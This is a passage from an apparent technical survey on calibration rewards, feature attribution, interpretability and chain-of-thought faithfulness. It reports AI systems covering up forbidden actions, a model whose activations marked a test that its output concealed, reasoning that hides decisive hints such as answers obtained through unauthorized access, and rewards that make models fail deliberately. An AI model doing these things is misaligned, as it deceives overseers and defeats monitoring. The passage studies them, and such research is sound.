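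The website Live in the Future cites figures from the evaluation company Artificial Analysis for GPT-5.5, a slightly newer model that OpenAI released in April 2026. The model answered 57% of the questions in a knowledge benchmark correctly. It answered close to 90% of the remaining questions wrongly instead of declining, a share called the hallucination rate. All these models are older than the leading ones of late 2026, which could decline to answer at quite different rates.

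The grading argument explains an incentive to guess but does not show how much of the problem that incentive causes. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that users rarely state a penalty for wrong answers, so a model that abstains well under a stated penalty might still guess in ordinary conversation.

### Training with a reward for calibration

Training creates the same incentive. In reinforcement learning, a program generates answers, gives each a reward, and adjusts the parameters to make highly rewarded answers more likely. For mathematics and factual questions, the reward is usually 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so the model's stated confidence does not affect the reward.

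Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, have the model state a confidence q after its answer and subtract a squared error:

reward = z − (q − z)²

where z is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. If the answer has a probability p of being right, the expected reward is

p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q²

If an answer has probability p of being right and the model states confidence q, the expected reward is 2pq − q². Its slope with respect to q is 2(p − q), so it is highest at q = p, where it equals p². For example, an answer with a 60% chance of being right earns 0.36 on average at a stated confidence of 0.6, but only 0.20 at a stated confidence of 1. Because p² rises with p, the model does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

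One study trained Qwen2.5-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, on 20,000 questions that each came with several paragraphs of text. For two-thirds of the questions, some or all of the relevant paragraphs were removed so that the model would sometimes lack the information it needed. The model was then tested on similar questions and on six other data sets.

| Method | Accuracy, similar questions | ECE | Accuracy, other data sets | ECE |
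|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Ordinary reward, stated confidence | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Ordinary reward, token probabilities | 63.0% | 0.36 | 53.9% | 0.42 |
| Ordinary reward, probe | 63.0% | 0.10 | 53.9% | 0.38 |
| Ordinary reward, second network trained to judge answers | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| Reward with squared error | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

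With the ordinary reward, the ECE of 0.37 equals the error rate, as it would if the model assigned full confidence to every answer. Token probabilities were no better. By the time the model writes its final answer, its reasoning usually already contains that answer, so the last tokens have probabilities near 1 whether or not the reasoning was sound. Michael and colleagues found the same effect. The probe did well on familiar questions and badly on unfamiliar ones, as in other studies. The new reward generalized better than any alternative, but its ECE of 0.21 is still large.

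#### Rewards that pay for wrong answers

The reward of Damani and colleagues turns out to be a blend of the quizzes that Kalai and colleagues propose. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, prove a general result of which this is a special case. Imagine an examiner who draws the threshold t at random, with low values more likely according to the density 2(1 − t). The model answers whenever its stated confidence c is above t. Averaging over thresholds, a correct answer earns

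∫₀ᶜ 2(1 − t) dt = 1 − (1 − c)²

and a wrong answer costs

∫₀ᶜ 2(1 − t) × t/(1 − t) dt = c²

These are exactly the two values of the squared-error reward. Other densities give other rewards that also favor both honest confidence and correct answers.

Rewards outside this family can backfire. If developers double the squared-error term, the best expected reward becomes p − 2p(1 − p) = p(2p − 1), which is negative whenever p is below 0.5. A deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of 0 earns 0, so on hard questions the model does better by failing on purpose. With a logarithmic penalty of the same form as the negative log likelihood, this happens below about 65%. Tan and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model with each reward on questions like those of Damani and colleagues and measured its accuracy:

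| Reward | Easy questions | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 0.627 | 0.425 | 0.210 |
| Correctness and squared error | 0.632 | 0.418 | 0.203 |
| Correctness and doubled squared error | 0.530 | 0.232 | 0.096 |
| Correctness and logarithmic penalty | 0.202 | 0.062 | 0.020 |
| Squared error only | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

Some of the failing models replied "Unknown" with confidence 0. The doubled term did almost no harm on one set of mathematics problems but reduced accuracy to nearly zero on another.

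#### What the reward does not fix

A reward can only reinforce confidence values that the model produces. Wang, Luo and colleagues sampled answers from three models before any calibration training, and fewer than 5% of the answers had a stated confidence below 0.5 (*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, 2026). The training signal for each value is proportional to how often it occurs, so a model that states a confidence of 0.3 once in a thousand answers learns very little about when to state it.

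They trained one of the models, Qwen3-8B, with the squared-error reward. Its ECE fell, but its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones no better than before. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on a harder set of mathematics problems than on an easier set, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower. To fix this, they added a round of ordinary training before reinforcement learning, on examples that cover the whole range of confidence. The target for each answer is the average of the model's success rate on the question and the result of that answer, which is 1 if correct and 0 if wrong. If 30 of 50 attempts succeed, correct answers get a target of 0.8 and wrong ones 0.3. The added training improved the results of all five reinforcement learning methods they tried.

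The right target also depends on when the model states its confidence. Before reasoning, the target should be how often the model solves such a problem, so if 12 of 16 attempts succeed, it should be 0.75 for all of them. After reasoning, the target should be whether this particular answer is right. *CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) trains each estimate with its own target. On mathematics problems, this cut the ECE of a 7-billion-parameter model by 52.5% compared with the best method that used one estimate.

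Unfamiliar questions remain the hardest case. Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*, trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics and tested it on mathematics and other subjects. With the ordinary reward, the ECE was 0.32 on mathematics and 0.48 on the other subjects. The squared-error reward lowered these to 0.16 and 0.22. Their own method, which also asks the model for its confidence in its reasoning and penalizes high values when the answer is wrong, lowered them to 0.15 and 0.17.

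They also found a loss of accuracy that the theory does not predict. For a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, accuracy on mathematics was 59.5% with the ordinary reward, 52.1% with the squared-error reward and 56.7% with their method. The proof that calibration does not reduce accuracy applies to the best possible policy, and a real training run may stop well short of it.

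## Explaining why a network gave an answer

Good calibration doesn't show whether a network diagnosed pneumonia from the lung or from the hospital's stamp on the X-ray. Researchers look for the cause of an answer in parts of the input, the training examples, the network's internal computation and, for language models, the reasoning written before the answer.

### Crediting parts of the input

Feature attribution takes a network and one input, and assigns each feature of the input, such as a pixel or a word, a number representing its share of the credit for the output. For images, researchers usually display these numbers as a saliency map, which highlights the pixels with the most credit.

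The simplest attribution is the gradient, which measures how fast the output changes when one feature changes slightly. It can miss features that matter. Suppose an output equals x until x reaches 1 and then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, although the feature has raised the output from 0 to 1. Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) introduced in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, avoids this by adding up the gradients along a straight line from a baseline x′, such as a black image, to the actual input x:

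IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

With a baseline of 0, the gradient in the example is 1 over the first half of the line and 0 over the second half, so the attribution is 2 × 0.5 = 1. In general, the attributions of all the features add up to f(x) − f(x′).

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a group's winnings among its players. Here the players are the n features, and v(S) is the output when the features in the set S have their actual values and the rest have baseline values. Feature i receives

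φᵢ = Σ_S [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S with i added) − v(S)]

where the sum runs over every set S that doesn't contain i, and |S| is the number of features in S. This is the average amount that feature i adds to the output when the features join one at a time in random order.

Two different functions can produce identical attributions when both inputs are 1 and the baseline for each is 0. The first function outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1. An input adds nothing if it changes from 0 to 1 first, and adds 1 if it changes second. The two orders are equally likely, so each input gets 0.5. The second function outputs 1 when at least one input is 1. Whichever input changes first adds 1 and the other adds nothing, so each again gets 0.5. Yet setting one input back to 0 changes the first function's output to 0 and leaves the second's at 1.

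Twenty features have more than a million subsets, so programs estimate Shapley values from a sample of them. SHAP, a popular family of such methods, often fills in the features left out of a subset with values from training examples.

The choice of baseline affects the result. With a black image as the baseline, integrated gradients assigns 0 to every black pixel, because xᵢ − x′ᵢ is 0, even if a dark patch was the reason for the diagnosis. Integrated gradients and Shapley values can also give different attributions. For x₁ × x₂², with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1), integrated gradients assigns 1/3 to x₁ and 2/3 to x₂, while Shapley values assign 1/2 to each. Advocates of integrated gradients defend it with axioms, such as the requirement that networks computing the same function receive the same attributions. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) reviews several sets of axioms that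 single out the method, but notes that each proof fixes the class of attributions and the path in advance.

#### Randomization tests

A saliency map that outlines a bird may not explain the network's answer, since an edge detector could produce a similar picture without using the network. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed two tests of whether a map depends on what the network learned. The first replaces the learned weights with random ones, in all layers or one layer at a time, and compares the maps before and after. For a linear function w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the gradient is (w₁, w₂), so new weights give a new explanation. If a map barely changes, it can't help anyone debug the network, because everything the network learned is in its weights. The second test compares the map with one from a network trained on the same images with shuffled labels.

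*Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) reports that two popular methods, guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, did badly in tests by Adebayo and colleagues, who found that their maps were independent of both the parameters and the training data. But the outcome depends on the images as well as the method. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) describes tests on images that contain several objects, only one of which determines the label. Guided backpropagation and plain gradients both passed these tests. Passing doesn't establish that a map is correct, though, since nobody knows the correct map for a real image.

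#### The impossibility theorem

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proved a limit on methods that are both complete and linear, which include integrated gradients and SHAP. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the output minus the average output over the baseline inputs. It is linear if, when a model is a sum of single-feature functions, each feature gets the attribution it would get if its function were the whole model.

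With only one feature, completeness alone determines the attribution. Suppose a network gives a loan applicant a 0.7 chance of approval at her actual income and 0.2 at the baseline income. The attribution is the difference, 0.5, whatever the network predicts for incomes in between. The chance of approval might still be rising at her income, or it might have peaked earlier and be falling. She therefore can't tell from the attribution whether a higher income would help.

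The theorem extends this to many features. For any attribution value and any two ways the output might respond to a feature near the input, such as rising and falling, a sufficiently flexible class of models contains one model of each kind with exactly that value. Ordinary ReLU networks are flexible enough. The guaranteed rates of recognizing each response from the attribution therefore can't add up to more than 1, which is what flipping a coin achieves. The same limit applies to telling whether the output depends on the feature at all.

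These are worst cases over all the networks in a class, and training might favor networks whose attributions are informative. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore tested trained networks on five tabular and three image datasets. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients and two other local methods did much better on some of the tabular data, but on images they were also close to guessing. The image tests treated each pixel as a separate feature, so they don't show whether a bright region of a saliency map tends to cover the right object.

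The researchers recommend defining the question first and then querying the network repeatedly. To find out whether a network relies on a stamp, an auditor can vary the stamp's pixels and record the output. Suppose the auditor wants to know whether changing one pixel by up to 5% can move the output by 1%. Five random queries would detect such an effect 92% of the time, according to the researchers' formula, which assumes that the output never changes faster than the input. Varying ten pixels independently takes roughly 20,000 queries for a detection rate above 90%, because the number of queries grows exponentially with the number of features. A narrower question needs fewer queries, and two are enough to compare one X-ray with and without its stamp.

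### Tracing an answer to training examples

An input-level explanation might show that the network relies on the stamp without showing where it learned to. Training-data attribution estimates how a prediction would change if a particular training example were missing. Retraining without each example in turn would answer this directly, but a million examples would require a million training runs. An influence function needs only the trained network and returns one number per training example:

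change in test loss if z is removed ≈ (1/n) × ∇L(test)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

n is the number of training examples, and ∇L(z) contains the slopes of the loss on example z with respect to each parameter. The matrix H describes how the average training loss curves around the trained parameters. H⁻¹∇L(z)/n estimates how removing z would move the parameters, and multiplying by ∇L(test) converts that movement into a change in the loss on the test case.

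Suppose a model has one parameter w, which it predicts for every case, and its loss on a value z is ½(w − z)². If 100 training values average 4, training sets w to 4. For a training value of 9, the slope of the loss is 4 − 9 = −5 and H is 1, so removing that value should change w by about −0.05. The exact change is −0.0505. On a test case with a true value of 5, the slope is −1, so removing the 9 should raise the loss by about 0.05. The actual rise is 0.052. The 9 therefore helped with this prediction.

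Koh and Liang brought influence functions to modern machine learning in 2017. The formula assumes that training has reached the lowest point of a bowl-shaped loss, but a deep network's loss has many low points, and training usually stops before reaching one. The loss may also have zero or negative curvature in some directions, so that the Hessian H has no inverse or the formula gives misleading answers. As in the Laplace approximation, H is also far too large to store, so programs simplify it and add a constant to its diagonal. In 2020, Basu, Pope and Feizi found that influence estimates were fragile in deep networks and that their accuracy depended on depth, width and weight decay.

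Bae and colleagues argued in 2022 that much of the error comes from comparing the estimate with the result of retraining from scratch. In a deep network, the estimate instead approximates what would happen if training continued from the existing network with less weight on z and a penalty for changing the other predictions. Retraining from scratch can produce a quite different network, partly because of the random seed. An influence score can therefore be a reasonable guide to how the existing network would respond, even if it poorly predicts what another training run would produce.

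Duplicates cause a separate problem. If a training set contains 50 nearly identical X-rays with the same stamp, removing one changes very little, so each gets a small score. Removing all 50 might eliminate the fault, but adding up their scores may not predict that effect, because the formula is accurate only for small changes.

In 2023, Grosse and colleagues applied an approximate version of influence functions, which estimate how much each training example affects a model's output, to language models with up to 52 billion parameters. In the larger models, the most influential training passages tended to share a theme with the output, while in smaller models they more often shared its wording. But a passage's influence fell almost to zero when the researchers reversed the order of its key phrases, even though its meaning was much the same.

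### Tracing the computation inside the network

Methods that study internal mechanisms try to work out what a network's activations on an input represent and how they lead to the answer. Individual units can be confusing. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata (2026) recalls a famous unit in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation has been superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has units by giving each concept a direction in the space of activations. For example, two units can represent three concepts as (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). All three concepts change the first unit's value, so its behavior looks arbitrary. This works only if the concepts rarely occur together, because all three at once add up to zero.

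#### Feature dictionaries

A sparse autoencoder tries to recover such directions. It is a small second network that turns a list of activations x into a much longer list z, and then rebuilds x from it:

z = ReLU(Wx + b), x̂ = Dz + c

Training minimizes ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ zᵢ. The first term rewards an accurate copy, and the second pushes most entries of z to zero, so that each x is a combination of a few directions. These directions, also called features, are the columns of the dictionary D. Researchers label a feature by looking for what the inputs that activate it have in common. A dictionary can have millions of features, so *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* describes a system in which language models write and score the labels.

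A dictionary can leave out information that the network uses. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (Bushnaq, 2024) estimates that replacing a language model's activations at one layer with an autoencoder's copy usually made the model perform like one trained with less than a tenth or even a hundredth of the computation. The estimate is for autoencoders from 2024.

Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, now questions whether dictionaries are necessary, though he calls this a working hypothesis. He argues that architectural problems and weak tools caused most of the confusion in InceptionV1, the image model that convinced many researchers of superposition. Almost none of the units in its last layer were easy to interpret, but 99% to 100% were after ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same size and training data. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*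 (testingthewaters, 2026) summarizes a related Goodfire result for language models, in which removing the weakest 92% of certain neuron activations raised the loss by only 2.9%. The post adds that nobody outside the leading companies knows whether this applies to those companies' unpublished architectures.

#### Circuits and interventions

Labels describe what features respond to, but an explanation also has to show how the features combine. Circuit tracing replaces parts of the network with dictionary features for a single prompt and calculates how much each active feature contributes to later ones. It holds some of the network's nonlinear parts fixed at their values for that prompt, so each direct contribution is an activation times a weight. The result is a graph of these contributions from the words of the prompt to the answer.

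In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Anthropic researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku completed "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features that promote naming a capital to raise the logit for "Austin". A weaker path ran directly from Dallas to Austin. In a hypothetical example, a Texas feature with an activation of 2.0 and a weight of 0.8 on an "Austin" feature would contribute 1.6, while a capital feature with an activation of 1.5 and a weight of 0.4 would contribute 0.6. Switching off the Texas feature should then remove most of the support for "Austin".

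The researchers checked the graph by replacing the Texas features in the original model with features for California, and the model answered "Sacramento". Correlation alone could not have shown that the model used those features. A probe might read the name of the hospital from an X-ray network's activations with 99% accuracy even if the network never uses it in a diagnosis. If changing that part of the activations changes the diagnosis, the network does use it. A null result is harder to interpret, because another part of the network may compensate, and a forced change may produce activations that never occur naturally. Knowing where a network represents a fact also doesn't guarantee that anyone can edit it there. The Anthropic researchers said their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

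#### From complete accounts to practical tools

Progress toward a full account of such mechanisms has been slow enough that two leading teams have changed priorities. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports that Google DeepMind's team moved from ambitious reverse engineering to solving practical problems directly. Lindsey (2026) announced a similar decision at Anthropic on December 3, 2026, in *Interpretability team priorities update*. The Anthropic team had aimed to break networks into interpretable components and describe how these produce behavior, but it now favors work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

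One of Lindsey's reasons is that a complete account has proved difficult, while translating activations into text has gone better. Another is that models now do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's. A third is that AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators need to find out what drove those decisions.

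Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) introduced the natural language autoencoder, a tool for translating activations into words, in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. One copy of the language model describes an activation, and a second copy tries to rebuild the activation from the description. Training rewards descriptions that lead to accurate reconstructions. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* explains that descriptions can't be graded directly because nobody knows what an activation encodes. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model's activations represented the situation as a test, but its written output didn't mention this.

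Even when the copy is accurate, some statements in the description may be false, because the second model may rely on only some of the words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their findings with other methods. Lindsey reports that Anthropic uses monitors based on such tools in production, but that the tools are not yet reliable enough to be a main safeguard.

### A language model's written reasoning

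Language models can also write out their reasoning, or chain of thought, before they answer. Anyone can read this explanation without access to the network's activations. But training doesn't ensure that the text describes the computation that produced the answer. For example, in the Anthropic study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, the model added 36 and 59 along two parallel paths, one that estimated the sum and one that worked out its last digit. When asked how it got 95, it described adding the ones and carrying the 1, as taught in school.

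#### Hints that change the answer

Researchers can test whether a model's written reasoning reveals what influenced its answer without looking inside the model. They ask a multiple-choice question twice, once with a hint that points to a particular option. If the model switches to that option, the hint probably influenced it, and the written reasoning should mention this. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, had a second model judge whether the reasoning described the hint's effect; repeating the hint was not enough. When the hint was a Stanford professor's opinion, DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length, described its effect in 59% of the switched answers, compared with 7% for the corresponding model without that training.

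The rate for DeepSeek-R1 depended heavily on the kind of hint:

| Hint | Switched answers that describe its effect |
|---|---|
| A professor's opinion | 59% |
| A long argument for one option | 34% |
| A black square beside the correct option in earlier examples | 25% |
| An answer inserted as the model's own | 6% |
| The user's question "Are you sure?" | near 0% |

Chua and Evans suspect that ordinary training makes models less likely to mention what influenced their answers. When they used GPT-4o as a reward model to grade answers, it gave higher grades to those that left out the hint's effect. Models also switch answers by chance in about 1% to 5% of cases, so the hint may not have caused the switch in a few of the apparent omissions.

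*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) extended the experiment to 12 open-weight models and 498 questions. Hints changed 10,276 answers, and a Claude model judged that the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of those cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale and was largely unrelated to model size.

Young also scored the same texts with a keyword search, followed by a panel of three models for the unclear cases. The overall rate rose to 82.6%, and the ranking of the hints changed:

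| Hint | Claude judge | Keywords and panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model's supposed earlier answer | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor's opinion | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| An answer key in the question's metadata | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The answer expected by the automatic grader | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| An answer obtained through unauthorized access | 79.4% | 88.4% |

Much of the gap probably arises because a model can mention a hint without admitting that it relied on it. A text that contains the word "professor" can pass the keyword search, for example. The scoring method also affects which model looks best. Qwen3.5-27B ranks first by keyword search, at 98.9%, but seventh with the Claude judge, at 68.3%. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's study and 39% in a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues. Because Young used more explicit hints and a different judging standard, the higher score is not evidence that models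 have become more open about their reasons.

People who read only a model's final answer, and not its reasoning, see much less evidence of what influenced it. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a hint had changed the model's answer. In 55.4% of them, the reasoning contained words referring to the hint but the final answer did not. The reverse happened in only 0.5%.

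#### Is it still useful?

*CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) objects to treating a model's written reasoning as an explanation, and found that 16 of 42 medical AI papers treat it as one. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) replies that some reasoning that appears unfaithful is only incomplete, since a short text has to leave out some of what influenced the answer. But if the text omits the decisive influence, it is nearly as bad as an invented explanation for a reader who wants to know why a diagnosis was wrong.

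METR, an AI evaluation organization, argues in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) that written reasoning is better seen as a scratchpad than as a report. A model that needs the scratchpad to solve a long problem has to put useful information there, and a monitor can read it. A model doesn't need the scratchpad to use a one-word hint, so hint experiments may underestimate how much can be learned from the reasoning on hard tasks. The argument weakens as models become able to solve harder problems without writing anything, which is one of the changes that worry Lindsey.

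### What counts as a correct explanation of a failure

A correct explanation should name a cause that would have changed the answer had it been different, and it should predict other failures. Suppose the X-ray network gives a tuberculosis patient a 0.9 chance of pneumonia, and a saliency map highlights the hospital's stamp. The stamp's influence is then a hypothesis to test. If erasing the stamp lowers the probability to 0.3, while erasing a patch of the same size elsewhere leaves it at 0.9, the stamp contributed to this mistake. If adding the stamp to new X-rays from other hospitals also raises their probability of pneumonia, the explanation applies beyond this image.

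Combinations of causes can complicate these tests, as they did for the two functions with identical Shapley values. The stamp may matter only on overexposed films, so adding it to ordinary ones would have no effect. Or the scanner may leave a distinctive border that can produce the diagnosis by itself. Erasing only the stamp would then change nothing, and an auditor who stopped there would wrongly conclude that the stamp has no influence. Changing the stamp and the other feature separately and together distinguishes these cases.

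How far back an explanation must go depends on how it will be used. A hospital deciding whether to use the network tomorrow may need to know only that it is unreliable on stamped films. A developer also needs to know why. Perhaps most of the stamped training images came from a ward full of pneumonia patients. To test that explanation, the developer could retrain several networks on data in which the stamp is equally common for every disease and see whether the effect disappears. A language model's statement that it relied on the stamp needs the same tests.

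## Explaining why a network is uncertain

A doctor who learns that a network is uncertain about an X-ray may want to know why. If the film is blurred, a second film could resolve the uncertainty, but it would not help if the patient has a pacemaker and the training data contained no patients with one. An explanation of the network's answer may not explain its uncertainty, because the features that determine the answer can differ from those that make the network uncertain.

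The simplest case is an ensemble of two networks with a single input x, where one outputs x and the other outputs −x. Their average is always 0, so an explanation of the average prediction attributes nothing to x. But the variance of the two outputs is [x² + (−x)²] / 2 = x², all of which comes from x. For example, at x = 3 the prediction is 0 and the variance is 9.

The uncertainty in that example comes from disagreement. *Explaining Predictive Uncertainty with Information Theoretic Shapley Values* (Watson, O'Hara and colleagues, 2023) gives an example where it comes from noise. The outcome is normally distributed with mean X and standard deviation Z, and both features are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The best prediction is X, so ordinary Shapley values give X all the credit and Z none, even though Z alone determines how far the outcome is likely to fall from the prediction.

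There is also a practical reason to explain the uncertainty first. *Getting a CLUE* (Antorán, Bhatt and colleagues, 2020) points out that an uncertain answer may depend on chance details of training, such as the random starting parameters. An explanation of that answer would depend on them too.

### Attributing doubt to features

For text, an ordinary attribution method can reveal some sources of uncertainty. *Explaining Predictive Uncertainty by Looking Back at Model Explanations* (Chen, Du and Ji, 2022) looks for words whose removal raises a classifier's confidence. In one example, a classifier correctly labels a text as positive with 69% confidence, and removing "dreadful" and "hard" raises this to 93%. In film reviews, words such as "not" and "no" stood out as sources of uncertainty but not as reasons for a label. The method finds conflicting evidence. A review with neither praise nor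 criticism would also get low confidence, but it might contain no word that lowers the confidence.

Watson and colleagues replace the average prediction in the Shapley formula with the average entropy of the prediction when some features have their actual values and the rest vary. Doubling the standard deviation of a normal distribution adds 1 bit of entropy, so in their example X gets 0 and Z gets log₂ Z + 1.44 bits. The 1.44 makes Z's average contribution zero. If Z is 0.5, it adds 0.44 bits to the uncertainty, and if it is 0.25, it removes 0.56 bits.

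Watson and colleagues tested the method by adding a little noise to one feature in each of four small data sets, and the attributions singled out the altered feature. The method can also explain the aleatoric or epistemic part of an ensemble's entropy separately, but such an explanation is no more accurate than the split between the two parts. As is usual with Shapley values, the attributions take a lot of computation and depend on the choice of baseline.

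#### Variance from pairs of features

When an ensemble predicts a number, its variance has a structure that makes attribution easier. Bley, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Predictive Uncertainty by Exposing Second-Order Effects*, first explain each network's output separately, using any standard attribution method. They then calculate how the attributions vary together across the M networks:

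Rᵢⱼ = (1/M) Σₘ (aₘᵢ − āᵢ)(aₘⱼ − āⱼ)

Here aₘᵢ is the attribution of feature i in network m, and āᵢ is its average over the networks. The term Rᵢᵢ measures how much this attribution varies across the networks. For two different features, Rᵢⱼ is positive if their attributions tend to vary in the same direction and negative if they tend to vary in opposite directions. If each network's attributions add up to its output, all the terms add up to the variance of the networks' outputs.

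The table applies this to two ensembles, each with two networks, when both inputs are 1.

| The two networks | Outputs | Variance | From x₁ alone | From x₂ alone | From the pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ + x₂ and −x₁ − x₂ | 2 and −2 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| x₁ − x₂ and −x₁ + x₂ | 0 and 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | −2 |

The networks in the second row disagree about each feature but agree on this input. An explanation that showed only the single-feature terms would be the same for both rows, so it would wrongly attribute uncertainty to the features in the second row.

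Surprisingly, leaving out the pairs gave the best results in a benchmark by Bley and colleagues. They trained ensembles of ten networks on each of seven data sets and took the 100 most uncertain test cases from each. They then removed features in order of credit and scored how quickly the variance fell, with a lower score meaning a faster fall. Several of the methods use layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes credit for an output backward through the network one layer at a time.

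| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Covariance of LRP attributions, single features only | 0.269 |
| Covariance of LRP attributions, pairs divided between their features | 0.284 |
| LRP applied directly to the variance | 0.288 |
| Sampled Shapley values of the variance | 0.303 |
| Integrated gradients of the variance | 0.333 |
| Gradient of the variance | 0.482 |

The advantage over plain LRP is small, and sampled Shapley values did better on one of the seven data sets. The single-feature version also had the best average with Monte Carlo dropout, at 0.354 against 0.398 for plain LRP. The researchers suggest that the pair terms hold only near the original input, and that the test moves away from that input as it removes features.

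The pairs were more useful in a study of German electricity prices. An ensemble was especially uncertain during a storm in February 2020, and the strongest pair terms combined high renewable production with low demand around midnight. The researchers therefore suspected that the uncertainty depended on the difference between demand and renewable supply. Over the whole month, uncertainty tended to be higher when that difference was small.

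Attribution can also show what training data are missing. Bley and colleagues trained five networks to classify celebrity photographs as male or female, leaving out every picture with eyeglasses. On test photographs with eyeglasses, the explanations highlighted the glasses. Further training on the omitted pictures reduced the uncertainty attributed to the glasses and raised accuracy from 97.9% to 98.2%. However, the researchers examined the 100 photographs whose uncertainty had fallen most, which favored a clear result. The method would also miss errors that all five networks share.

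### Finding a change that would remove the doubt

CLUE, the method of Antorán and colleagues, looks for a small change to the input that would make the network more certain. Searching over the pixels directly tends to produce meaningless speckles that happen to lower the uncertainty. CLUE therefore searches with the help of a variational autoencoder, a generative model with two parts. An encoder compresses an input into a short list of numbers z, and a decoder turns such a list back into a realistic input. The search has four steps:

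1. Encode the original input x₀ to get a starting value for z.
2. Decode z into an input x, and compute the network's uncertainty H(x).
3. Adjust z to lower H(x) + λ × (total change from x₀), and return to step 2.
4. Stop when the sum barely improves, and show the difference between x and x₀.

The constant λ determines how heavily CLUE penalizes changes. Suppose one candidate lowers the uncertainty from 0.9 bits to 0.1 with a total change of 3, and another lowers it to 0.3 with a total change of 1. If λ is 0.2, the sums of the remaining uncertainty and λ times the change are 0.7 and 0.5, so CLUE selects the candidate with the smaller change. If λ is 0.05, the sums are 0.25 and 0.35, so it selects the one with the larger change. Starting from slightly different values of z can also lead to different explanations of the same uncertainty.

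In a user study, Antorán and colleagues showed participants one case about which a network was uncertain and a similar one about which it was certain. Participants then predicted whether the network would be certain about a third. The cases came from data on law students' grades and on criminal reoffending. The researchers compared four ways of choosing the certain case, with ten machine learning graduate students answering 18 questions for each.

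| Source of the certain case | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| CLUE | 82.2% |
| Chosen by another person | 62.2% |
| Random | 61.7% |
| One step along the gradient of the uncertainty | 52.8% |

The gap between CLUE and the other methods is large given 180 answers per method, though answers from the same student are not independent. The gradient method did worse than a random example, which suggests that a poor explanation of uncertainty can mislead people. The study measured how well people could predict the network's uncertainty, not whether they made better decisions with its help.

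CLUE's explanations also depend on the generative model. A weak autoencoder can't reproduce unusual details, so encoding and decoding an ambiguous handwritten digit can be enough to make the network more certain about it. CLUE then highlights the details the autoencoder lost, whether or not they caused the uncertainty. Antorán and colleagues found that larger autoencoders made fewer unnecessary changes. In tests on artificial data with known uncertainty, CLUE did best on digit images, while a method that masks features and fills them in often did better on small tables.

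### Known and unknown names in language models

A language model may be uncertain about a single fact, such as where an athlete was born, so researchers have looked inside models for signs that they recognize the name. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) asked Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. They then searched sparse autoencoder dictionaries for features that were active on only one of the two groups.

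The best features worked across all four types of name. The "known" feature was active on "Michael Jordan" and the film title "12 Angry Men", and the "unknown" feature on "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men". Strengthening the "unknown" feature made the smallest model refuse almost every question about unknown names, and even one about a famous player. Strengthening the "known" feature could make the model invent facts about a fictional player, Wilson Brown, although it reduced refusals only slightly on average. The effects were weaker in larger models.

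Ferrando and colleagues traced part of the mechanism to attention, which lets a model use information from earlier tokens. The "unknown" feature reduced how much later parts of the model attended to the name, so less information about it reached the answer. The dictionaries came from the base model, but the features also controlled refusals in the chat model. Later training therefore seems to have reused a signal from pretraining.

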